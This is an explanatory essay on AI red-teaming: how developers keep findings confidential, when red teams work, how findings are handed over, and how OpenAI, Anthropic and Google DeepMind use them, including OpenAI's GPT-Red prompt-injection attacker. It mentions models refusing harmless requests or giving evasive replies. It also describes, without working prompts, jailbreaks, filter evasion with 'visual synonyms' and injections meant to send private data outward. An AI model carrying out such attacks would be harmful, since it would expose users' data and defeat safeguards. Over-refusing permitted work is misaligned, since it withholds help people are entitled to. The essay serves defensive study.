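# Integrating red teams into machine learning development while keeping sensitive information confidential

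## What is AI red-teaming, and what about it has to be kept secret?

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI model or system, with its developer's permission, to find failures before someone else does. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides on its release. The attackers, called the red team, may be people, programs or both. They might try to get weapon instructions from a chatbot, or make an image generator draw something its rules forbid. A failure they have demonstrated, together with the evidence needed to reproduce it, is called a finding. Secrecy matters because criminals can use the same evidence to reproduce the failure.

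The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, and the RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems, and the AI field borrowed it from there.

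People still disagree about how much the term "AI red-teaming" covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, defined it as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, object that this leaves open who should take part, with what resources, and how anyone should report the results. In the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' models described red-teaming as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while a risk manager described it as testing in advance to keep the model from outputting harmful content. Majumdar and colleagues want an even broader definition, in which a red team questions a project's assumptions before anyone has built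 anything. Nearly all of these definitions include an adversarial element, which produces the material worth keeping secret.

### How red-teaming differs from other tests

Red-teaming is one method of evaluation, which means any systematic assessment of an AI system. Another method is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that every model receives in the same form. A red team instead changes its inputs in response to what the model does, which is how *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two. Benchmark scores can therefore be compared across models, while red teams find failures that nobody had thought to write a question about. For instance, OpenAI's testers got past the filter on sexual images in its DALL-E image generator by using "visual synonyms", words for permitted things that look like the forbidden ones.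 *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company strengthened the filter before release.

In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking overlap. A program can generate thousands of attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, which looks much like a benchmark score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes this point about automated methods, and cites the developer Anthropic's view of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests. Red-team findings also become benchmarks. When red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, OpenAI built further evaluations around that ability. But once an attack becomes a fixed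 test item, it can get into the training data, as with any fixed test, and a good score may then only mean that the model has seen the question.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the tester draws out its best performance, for example whether it can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure. Red-teaming, in the narrow sense, tests whether an attacker can make the model do something it is supposed to refuse. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which came out of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters because a model may give a useless answer about a pathogen either because it lacks the information or because it refuses to share it, and safety depends on the refusal only in the second case. CSET suggests testing the model both with and without its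 safeguards to show what they contribute, which requires giving testers a version that the public never gets.

An audit is a formal check of an organisation or system against a stated standard. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. That seems right, because staff who expect to be graded have a reason to keep quiet about the parts that worry them. A red team also cannot give a system a pass, because, as CSET puts it, it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

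### How a developer builds a model

Understanding the rest of the subject requires a rough picture of how a model is developed. The stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

- **Data.** The developer gathers text, images and computer code, much of it from the internet, and filters it. Filtering can take out private information and dangerous knowledge. It can also miss them, and it can let in published test questions along with their answers.
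- **Pre-training.** The model learns general patterns from this material over weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips. What it learns sits in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model at one point in its training.
- **Post-training.** The developer then shapes how the model responds. It trains on examples of good answers, and it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Here a model learns to refuse certain requests, and here developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them.
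- **Safeguards.** A safeguard is any measure that prevents harmful use or behaviour. Refusal training is one, and it lives in the weights. Others sit around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs. The model together with these parts and its interface makes up the system that people actually use: GPT-5 is a model, ChatGPT a system.
- **Release.** Most leading developers offer access through a website or a programming interface and keep the weights to themselves. Some publish the weights. A developer that does so cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.
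- **Operation.** After release the developer watches how people use the system, closes abusive accounts, adjusts filters and sometimes trains the model further.

A red team can work at any of these stages, and what it can see depends on the stage. An early checkpoint has few safeguards, so the team can observe the model's raw capabilities. With a finished product, the team can test the defences an attacker would face, but attackers may already have access to the product by then.

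### Four kinds of confidentiality

Talk of "keeping red-teaming confidential" mixes up several obligations that protect different people and call for different remedies.

**Developers keep secrets from testers**, including the weights, the source code, the training methods and the existence of unreleased models. A thief with the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model out of the developer's sight. Ahmad and colleagues note that outside testers often have research or business interests of their own, and that seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage. They suggest internal red teams where intellectual property or legal constraints make outside ones impractical. Secrecy can also weaken the tests. Charnock (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observes that external evaluators often have limited access, information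 and time, which can make their work less rigorous. More access can reduce false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that a test fails to detect, but it also makes security harder.

**Red teams keep some attacks from the engineers who train the model**, even engineers they trust, so that they can test whether fixes work. If engineers train the model on a set of attack prompts, it may learn to refuse those prompts and little else. Rerunning the same prompts will then show success, even though real attackers could get through by rewording them. A red team may therefore disclose some attacks for repair and withhold others to check whether the repair generalises. Test sets need the same protection for the same reason.

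**Red teams and developers keep findings from the public.** Ahmad and colleagues call these findings information hazards because publishing a little-known jailbreak, an attack that gets around a model's safeguards, can speed up misuse. They recommend strict access rules and responsible disclosure. A report often includes both the attack and the model's answer. A fix may make the attack worthless, so an embargo until the fix is ready suits the attack. But if the answer was a working recipe for a toxin, no change to the model makes the recipe less dangerous, so a temporary embargo doesn't help.

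Organisations vary widely in how much they publish about red-teaming. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, three led to public examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks. In the national security work, the organisation kept the specifics private because it judged them too sensitive to share without a responsible disclosure process. The six cases show that no common standard existed, but they are weak evidence of how common each practice is across the industry, because they were chosen from what companies had already made public. CSET considers companies' reticence understandable, because their data is proprietary and revealing how anyone tests software for holes carries risk, but participants of every background at its workshop wanted more openness. Ji and Shea-Blymyer blame inconsistent reporting for a gap between the information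 red teams produce and what the field needs to improve, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. Some of what outsiders lack may therefore be missing because nobody wrote it down in a usable form, in which case lifting secrecy would not supply it.

**Red teams and developers owe confidentiality to third parties.** Testers and developers cannot agree to share a secret that belongs to someone else. Classified knowledge is the hardest case. A government specialist may recognise that a chatbot's account of a weapon is correct, but telling an engineer without clearance which sentence is correct would reveal the secret. Personal data is a more common concern. OpenAI's red-teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes produced speech imitating the user's own voice, and a recording of that failure contains an imitation of a real person.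 Testers may also have reasons to stay anonymous, particularly if they probe for weapons knowledge or criminal methods. Ahmad and colleagues list testers' backgrounds and areas of focus among the details a developer might disclose, and readers can learn a good deal about a team's competence from these without knowing anyone's name.

The table breaks the four kinds down into the information that people actually handle.

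| Information | Who holds it | Who needs it | Who must not have it | If it leaks | If the holder shares too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and source code | Developer | Testers who study the model's internals | Thieves, competitors, hostile states | Others can run the model and strip its safeguards | Testers see only outputs and may miss hidden failures |
| Unreleased models and checkpoints | Developer | Red team, before release | Competitors and the general public | Rivals gain a head start; unguarded versions answer harmful requests | Testing begins after users face the risk |
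| Withheld attacks and test sets | Red team or evaluator | Independent scorers; those who decide on release need the scores | People who train or patch the model | Good scores no longer show that a fix generalises | Trainers cannot repair failures they never see |
| Working attacks on a live system | Red team and developer | Engineers who maintain safeguards; other developers with the same flaw | People who would misuse them | Misuse begins before the fix | The flaw stays open, perhaps in several products |
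| Dangerous knowledge in a model's answers | Red team and developer | A few experts who judge its severity | The public and most staff | The knowledge stays usable after any patch | Nobody can check the severity rating |
| Classified knowledge | Government | Testers with clearance; the developer needs their conclusion | Anyone without clearance | Harm to national security; possible prosecution | The developer cannot tell a correct answer from a harmless error |
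| Personal data in prompts, outputs and logs | Red team and developer | Engineers who fix the fault, with names masked where possible | Everyone else | Harm to the person concerned; legal liability | Engineers cannot trace where the data came from |
| Testers' identities | Developer or testing firm | Those who pay, supervise and support the testers | Anyone who might threaten or pressure them | Harassment or coercion | Readers cannot judge expertise or conflicts of interest |

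### Why each recipient is a trade-off

A red-team finding, such as a jailbreak, is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming is performative without a process for tracking findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes. But each additional recipient raises the chance that a finding will be misused or leaked, or that a test will be spoiled.

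Suppose each recipient of a red-team report has a probability *p* of leaking it, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a hundred, that chance is about 5% with five recipients and about 63% with a hundred. Real recipients differ, and an engineer reading the report on a locked-down machine is a smaller risk than someone on a mailing list. Most of the benefit of sharing the report comes from the few engineers who can patch the system. The next large gain comes only when it reaches another developer whose model has the same flaw, or an official who can delay a release. Most other recipients add risk and hardly any protection.

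The people best placed to act on a finding are sometimes the ones whose knowledge of it does harm. The team that trains the model can do more about an attack than anyone else, but once it has trained the model on that attack, the attack is a poor test of its work. Shortening the distribution list does not prevent this, but sending people only the parts they need helps. Engineers need the prompt, the executive who decides on release needs the severity, and an outside expert may need the model's answer without the method that produced it. In their checklist for red-teaming exercises, Feffer and colleagues ask who will have access to the reports, when and why, and require organisers to justify withholding or delaying any detail.

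## At what points in development can a red team work, and what should it hand over?

A red team can start work before anyone has written code and continue until the developer shuts the system down. The earlier it starts, the more it can influence the system, because a developer can change a plan in an afternoon if the team objects to it. A team that arrives a week before release can usually achieve little more than a new filter or a delay.

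Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages and list things for a red team to examine at each: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Their framework is a proposal that draws on cybersecurity and systems theory, and documented practice covers much less of the life cycle. *Organization Matters*, an interview study of 17 people in China, reports that red-teaming often began only after engineers had built the software (eleven interviewees) and occasionally just before public release (four).

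### What a red team can examine at each stage

At the start of a project there is no model to test, so the red team looks for flaws in the plan. It needs the project proposal and a chance to raise concerns with the people who can cancel the project. Majumdar and colleagues want the red team to ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the system might hurt and how an adversary could misuse it. They also want the developer to write down what the system must never do. Skipping this step makes later work harder. Ahmad and colleagues describe how, after a round of testing, OpenAI staff have to work out which of the troubling examples break an existing policy and, where no policy applies, whether to write one.

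During design, the red team needs the architecture diagrams, a list of outside components and the monitoring plans. It can still influence which tools the model may use, where the filters sit and what the system logs. One tester in *Organization Matters* described a review that came too late. His team was testing weather-prediction software and found a way into the systems behind it, where it could pause the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the architecture.

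At the data stage, the red team needs to be able to search the training data, or at least see a record of where each part came from. It can look for private information, groups of people the data barely covers, and poisoned samples, which an attacker has planted to influence what the model learns. Developers can fix these problems before training, but afterwards they may have to train the model again. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a Data & Society study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind researchers tested a language model and discovered that its training data contained one offensive joke hundreds of times. They recommended removing the joke before future training runs, but this would not fix the model they had tested.

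Access matters most during development. The red team needs checkpoints, and to look for tampering it also needs the code and the list of third-party libraries. Results from a checkpoint without safeguards can guide the first rounds of post-training. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that such a model is harder to use, generally does not show everything the finished model will be able to do, and may take separate technical work to make available. Its failures may also disappear by the next version. A checkpoint with some safeguards lets testers see whether refusals hold while the developer can still change the training and is only starting to build the filters around the model.

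Most of the practitioners Singh and colleagues interviewed preferred to red-team just before deployment, after other assessments. By then everyone knows what the product is for. Testers need access to the model and its filters through the same interface that users will have. They can still affect whether the developer releases the system, to whom and with which restrictions. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this is the last chance to avoid releasing a dangerous ability. The version they test may still lack the account enforcement and misuse detection that operate after launch.

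The time left before the release decision limits what a test at this stage can achieve. If testing takes three weeks, fixing the flaws two and retesting one, the red team has to start at least six weeks before the decision. If it starts only three weeks before, its report arrives on the day of the decision, and the developer must either postpone the release or release the model with known flaws.

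Maintenance begins once people are using the system. The red team needs the live product and, ideally, usage logs and monitoring alerts. It can show that an alarm fails to go off or that the model's behaviour has drifted, and the developer can respond by adjusting filters, retraining or going back to an earlier version. One algorithm auditor told Singh and colleagues that testers before release can only imagine how people will use a product, so he wanted a further study of its actual effects after launch. He seems right, but the later study can't replace the earlier test, because by then users have already met the failures.

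When a system is retired, its data, logs and backups remain, along with the red team's archive of attacks. Majumdar and colleagues point out that records of old failures can help the people who build the successor but need careful handling. Someone has to decide what to delete and what to pass on. Otherwise, the new team may repeat old mistakes, and working attacks may be left in a forgotten backup.

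Few developers could afford a full red-team exercise at every stage. One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team ran one only for major releases, because testing every setting would be expensive and would slow down experiments. Cheaper automated tests have to cover the versions in between, and the exercises can produce good ones.

### How OpenAI tests, and what Google and Microsoft have published

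OpenAI has brought in external testers before major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Its process, as Ahmad and colleagues described it in November 2024, starts with threat modelling, or working out in advance what could go wrong and how. Ideally, each area of testing has a hypothesis about what the risk is, whom it would harm, and who or what would cause it. OpenAI employees generally set the first priorities because they have seen early test results and know which abilities they expect to improve. The external testers then narrow or widen the list.

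The threat model helps determine who should test. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading images and biased portrayals. The company also considers testers' languages, location, age, gender and education, since a chemist in California may miss an insult that a speaker of another language would notice.

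OpenAI then decides which version the testers receive, from an early checkpoint without safeguards to the released product, and which interface they use. An API lets testers send many prompts automatically, the consumer product shows them what a user would see, and a dedicated feedback platform can display several answers side by side. Written instructions describe the model as far as OpenAI considers appropriate, along with its safeguards and the priorities for testing. When OpenAI is looking for new risks, it often lets testers explore freely. More structured exercises may prescribe the subject, the threat model and the form of the results.

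Testers usually record their findings in a set format, which commonly includes the prompt and the model's answer (or the whole conversation), the category of harm, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for that level. The reasons help others compare findings that different testers gave the same rating.

Some findings then become automated tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps concerning misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts like theirs. In DALL-E 3, a language model writes the request that the image generator receives. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it acceptably, so OpenAI could repeat the test without calling the testers back. The classifier is the weak point, since any mistake in its judgement recurs every time the test runs.

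Google DeepMind's 2022 experiment used automation from the start. One language model generated prompts meant to provoke offensive replies from another, and a classifier judged the replies. According to Singh and colleagues, the experiment tested about ten times as many prompts as an Anthropic study in which paid crowdworkers did the attacking. This method also gives the developer a large collection of prompts and replies to reuse. But because this was a research experiment, we can learn little from it about how Google decides whether to release a product.

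In 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, worked with eleven other organisations to publish ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. Having common names for these methods helps with confidentiality, because a tester can tell another team which kind of attack worked without sending the prompt. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the experience of Microsoft staff. Majumdar and colleagues cite it to support their complaint that many red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it. That complaint applies less to OpenAI's process, which includes tests of the released system, than to DeepMind's experiment.

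### What a complete handover contains

A report in OpenAI's format describes what went wrong and how badly, but the common elements that Ahmad and colleagues list do not include who must repair the fault or by when. Majumdar and colleagues call for tracking and checking, which would fill part of this gap. They also want developers to rank the problems and make sure that repairs cause no new ones. A complete handover combines both approaches and adds the name of the person responsible for the repair and a deadline. The table shows what such a record might contain for an invented finding, and which parts can go to people who should not see the attack.

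| Field | Invented example | Can others see it without learning the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction steps | Exact prompts, settings and tools; succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts | The count, yes; the prompts, no |
| Harm | Model gives detailed self-harm instructions | Yes, without the model's answer |
| Severity | High: a distressed user could trigger it by accident | Yes, if the reason leaves out the method |
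| Affected versions | All checkpoints since 3 March; not the live product | Yes, though it tells an attacker where to look |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of refusal training, by name | Yes |
| Deadline | 14 days, and in any case before release | Yes |
| Retest by the finder | Original prompts: 0 of 50. Reworded prompts: 6 of 50. Still open | The counts, yes; the rewordings, no |
| Regression test | Test 114, run on every later checkpoint; last result: failed | The number and result, yes; the prompts, no |

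A developer can safely share most of the record more widely than the attack itself. It can keep one file with the prompts and the model's answers for the few people who need them, and another with everything else. The executive who decides on release and a manager checking for overdue repairs can both work from the second file without reading the self-harm instructions.

The record should include the number of attempts because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An engineer who tries the attack once and gets a refusal may conclude that the tester was wrong. For the same reason, a failed attack in a retest is poor evidence of a repair unless the record says how many times the attack was tried. If an attack still works one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With fifty attempts, the chance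 falls to about 0.5%.

The person who found the failure should do the retest. An engineer will naturally try the prompts in the report, while the finder knows which variations came close and can tell whether the repair has only blocked one wording. (Whether the finder should keep some attacks back for the retest is discussed later.) Each finding should also have a named owner, because if it belongs to "the safety team", everyone on the team can assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

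A regression test checks that an old fault has not returned. Later training can undo an earlier repair, so the test has to run on each new checkpoint. It should also include harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. Singh and colleagues pair the violation rate, or how often the model breaks a safety policy, with the false refusal rate, or how often it turns down a harmless prompt. They caution that rates measured on red-team prompts do not show how often either problem occurs in normal use.

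### What happens to unwelcome findings

Even when a red team reports its findings on a good form, developers may not act on them. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming was "kind of a waste of time" where developers had no process for feeding results back into their work. Another observed that people who can diagnose a problem may not know how to fix it. Showing a shocking picture that a model has produced is much easier than explaining why the model produced it, which may be why finding problems gets more attention than fixing them.

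In some cases managers discouraged the red team. On the fifth day of one exercise in *Organization Matters*, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win because this would save trouble later. The weather-software team got the system to generate false disaster reports with some entertaining touches, and the leaders at first thought these might make good publicity. As the attacks continued, they became furious and ordered the team to stop.

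Both testers did outsourced work, so being outsiders did not protect them. They were also at a disadvantage in numbers and rank. On a government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern would find it very hard to tell a group of senior engineers that the product isn't ready.

Other findings never reach the developer. Some contracted testers told Singh and colleagues that they had kept a safety issue from the company that hired them. They had signed non-disclosure agreements meant to keep findings from the public, and they feared that if they reported the issue, speaking or writing publicly about it later would break the agreement.

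Interviews establish that managers sometimes suppress findings, and they suggest how, but they don't show how common any of this is. *Organization Matters* recruited its interviewees partly through personal referrals. More than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming, and several were university researchers. The interviews that Singh and colleagues quote date from 2023. Direct observation would be better evidence, but researchers seldom get the chance. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used interviews with 22 practitioners partly because companies often do this work in confidential settings and academics usually keep theirs confidential until publication.

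### Where the red team should sit

A red team that works beside the engineers knows about recent changes and can explain failures in person. Several people in *Organization Matters* both simulated attacks and worked out where and how to fix the problems. Combining the two jobs is fast, and a small company may have no alternative, but it leaves people judging their own repairs.

Working closely with developers can also make a red team's attacks predictable. One researcher in the study said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the faults that the training suggests, and so try the attacks the defenders expect. On another project, a manager told an external expert to use his imagination and avoid attacks that had already appeared online, because the engineers would have fixed those. Perhaps they had, but the instruction meant that nobody on the red team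 would check, even though a regression test would have shown within minutes whether the fixes worked.

A red team can also be too distant from its organisation, in which case people ignore it. Singh and colleagues contrast red-teaming with auditing, where the examiner must have no stake in the organisation's interests. A red team is supposed to improve its host, and needs to understand how the host works. It also needs to stay independent enough to reach conclusions that colleagues dislike, because a team that is too close to the organisation comes to share its assumptions.

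A developer can reconcile the two needs more easily by separating daily contact from the chain of command. Red-teamers can sit with the engineers, read the code and help with repairs, while reporting to an executive who isn't responsible for the launch date. The product manager can dispute a severity rating in writing but cannot change it, and only the red team can mark a finding as closed. Neither interview study set out to compare reporting lines, so this arrangement's benefits are inferred from the pressures that testers described. The arrangement would not have been enough on the weather project, where the objections came from the leadership itself. In such a case, the red team needs a way to take its findings to the board or to someone outside the company, which is why a later section considers embedded assessors.

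### What AI red teams can learn from cybersecurity

Computer security has had decades to work out what a red team and its host owe each other. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of that older practice. They use counts from an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. Every one of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported any of these four stages:

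- pre-engagement, in which the parties agree on the scope and the rules;
- scanning, which maps the parts of the system that an attacker could reach;
- vulnerability analysis, which works out which weaknesses are worth pursuing;
- exploitation of the ordinary software around the model.

The omissions matter because an attacker will use whichever way in is easiest. A chatbot may refuse every dangerous request while a badly configured server exposes its users' conversations. Published papers don't fully show what companies do, however. OpenAI, for example, settles the scope, the threat model and the form of the results before testing begins, which is pre-engagement work, whatever it is called. The absence of scanning and software attacks is more worrying because it fits Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that red teams look mainly at models.

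Some researchers reject the merger because they believe that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore this distinction. Their reply is convincing for a product with many software parts, but weaker for harms that may involve no attacker, such as bad advice to a distressed teenager. For those risks, they also recommend bringing in psychologists and other specialists.

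The most useful thing to borrow is probably the rules of engagement, a document both sides agree on before the first attack. Sinha and colleagues set out each side's duties. The host defines the scope, the kinds of attacker to imitate and the evidence it wants. It gives legal protection to testers who act in good faith, allows them to publish after a grace period, and keeps them informed about disclosure. The red team contributes its experience to the rules, stays within them, and reports what it finds through the agreed channels. It must demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for its severity, and the host must work with the red team on the repair.

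Agreeing on written rules in advance would have helped with several of the failures above. The rules can set a deadline for repairs before anyone knows how embarrassing the findings will be. They can establish that reporting a problem to the developer never breaches the confidentiality agreement. They can also name who may stop a test and on what grounds, so a manager who intervenes on day five to make the defenders win would be breaking a written agreement.

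The usual routine needs one change for AI because many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, whereas a software engineer can often close a security hole with a few lines of code. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause model errors, for more than a decade with little progress. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend treating such a weakness as a class and each specific attack as an instance of it. In the handover record, a successful retest closes the instance, but the class stays open, with its own owner and further safeguards to make the next attack harder.

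## How do red-team findings change a model?

A developer can respond to a red-team finding in five main ways. It can teach the model which of two replies is better, train it on the attack itself, add a filter, repair the software around the model, or hold back the release. The two kinds of training change the weights, so the protection remains when the model is used in another product. A filter or a software patch protects only the product it belongs to, but a developer can sometimes install one within a day.

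These routes require engineers to see different amounts of the attack.

| Route | What the developer changes | What engineers need from the attack | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The weights, using a second model that scores replies | The conversation, two replies, and the tester's choice between them | The tester's name and working notes |
| Adversarial training | The weights, using the attack as an exercise | The exact attack and a way to judge whether it succeeded | A full harmful answer, if the exercise rewards refusal |
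| Classifier | A filter on inputs or outputs | Many examples to block and similar ones to allow | Some dangerous details, if a harmless stand-in has the same form |
| Product or security patch | Code, settings or account enforcement | Steps that reproduce the fault | Dangerous content, if a harmless test file triggers the same fault |
| No release, or a restricted one | Who can use the model | Severity, success rate and the prospects for a repair | The prompt and the model's answer |

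Engineers can train a model on red-team attacks without reading them. This limits how many people handle dangerous text, but the attacks can still no longer serve as a fair test of that model.

### Preference data: choosing the worse of two replies

Anthropic ran a well-documented experiment with preference data in 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe how 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each size came in four types, and the workers did not know which one they were attacking:

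- **Plain:** a language model that had seen one sample conversation, so that it would answer like an assistant.
- **Prompted:** a model that had seen 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- **Rejection sampling:** the prompted model, with a second model choosing the least harmful of its drafts.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the prompted model after further training to write replies that the second model scores highly.

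After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to catch a failure and gave Anthropic a labelled pair of replies. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

Anthropic used these pairs to train the second model, a preference model, which gives less harmful replies higher scores. The pairs came from the largest prompted model, which is why workers attacked that model 17,739 times. In the standard version of this method, the predicted probability that people will judge reply A less harmful than reply B is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is A's score minus B's. If A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the workers' choices as well as possible. Anthropic also trained the preference model on separate judgements of helpfulness,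 to discourage needless refusals.

For rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 drafts of each reply, and the worker saw the two that the preference model ranked highest. Suppose that an attack makes each draft harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the preference model always ranks harmless drafts above harmful ones. A harmful reply reaches the worker only if at least 15 of the 16 drafts are harmful, which has probability *p*¹⁶ + 16*p*¹⁵(1 − *p*). This is about 0.03% if *p* is 0.5, but about 51% if *p* is 0.9. Rejection sampling is therefore very good at removing occasional bad replies but much weaker against an attack that nearly always works.

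In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This takes a lot of computing power once, whereas rejection sampling needs 16 drafts every time someone asks a question.

Whether larger models were harder to attack depends on how attack success is measured. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four types of model. Rejection sampling was the hardest type to attack, although Ganguli and colleagues thought this might be because its replies tended to be evasive. By the preference model's scores, however, models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest did as well as rejection sampling. The other three types showed no trend.

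The improvement with size is weaker evidence than it looks, because reinforcement learning had trained those models to raise the same kind of score that was used to measure them. The human ratings were not fully reliable either. When reviewers judged a sample of the attacks again on the five-point scale, their agreement was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

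*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and found that size did not predict robustness. The ranking of the models also changed with the measure of success. Buyers therefore can't assume that a larger model is safer. However, the models differed in much more than size, so the comparison does not refute a trend within one company's models.

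Preference data helps protect confidentiality because engineers can use a trained preference model to score new replies without reading the attacks in its training data. Anthropic nevertheless published its attacks, a decision discussed in a later section.

### Adversarial training: OpenAI's GPT-Red

People can't write attacks fast enough to supply the number and variety that this kind of training needs, so OpenAI has trained a model to attack instead. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated attacker that searched for flaws in OpenAI's browser agent so that engineers could patch them. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as opening web pages or sending email. In July 2026, OpenAI presented a much larger successor, GPT-Red.

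GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means slipping a model instructions that conflict with what its user or developer wants. A direct injection comes in a message to the model. An indirect one hides in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training method called self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models improve against each other. One round goes as follows:

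1. The training program picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's files, and a defending model to carry it out.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft.
4. Automatic checks examine the final attack. If it breaks the rules, for instance by altering something that an outsider couldn't touch, GPT-Red earns nothing.
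5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

The defender has to finish its task because otherwise it could win by doing nothing. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, whereas a mixed group made it look for each model's particular weaknesses.

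OpenAI built its attacker model, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5, using roughly as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. It then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the attacker with participants in a 2025 red-teaming competition. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

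The results for GPT-5.6 vary greatly with how much the test differed from the training:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | What OpenAI had kept out of training | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | The test environments | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | The scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | The attacks and the scenarios | None, after correction of one grading error |
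| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks in unfamiliar datasets and on coding agents | The strongest attacks, the datasets and all coding-agent tasks | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |

The last row shows an improvement and is the most informative about new threats, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* gives OpenAI's figures for some of the strongest attacks, of which more than 90% worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. The human attacks are a weaker test, since people wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

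GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement. OpenAI had also used earlier versions of the attacker to train several previous models. A controlled experiment with a smaller model provides better evidence that self-play works. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that kept learning with attackers that did not, and found that training against the learning attacker made the defender more robust, and did so faster.

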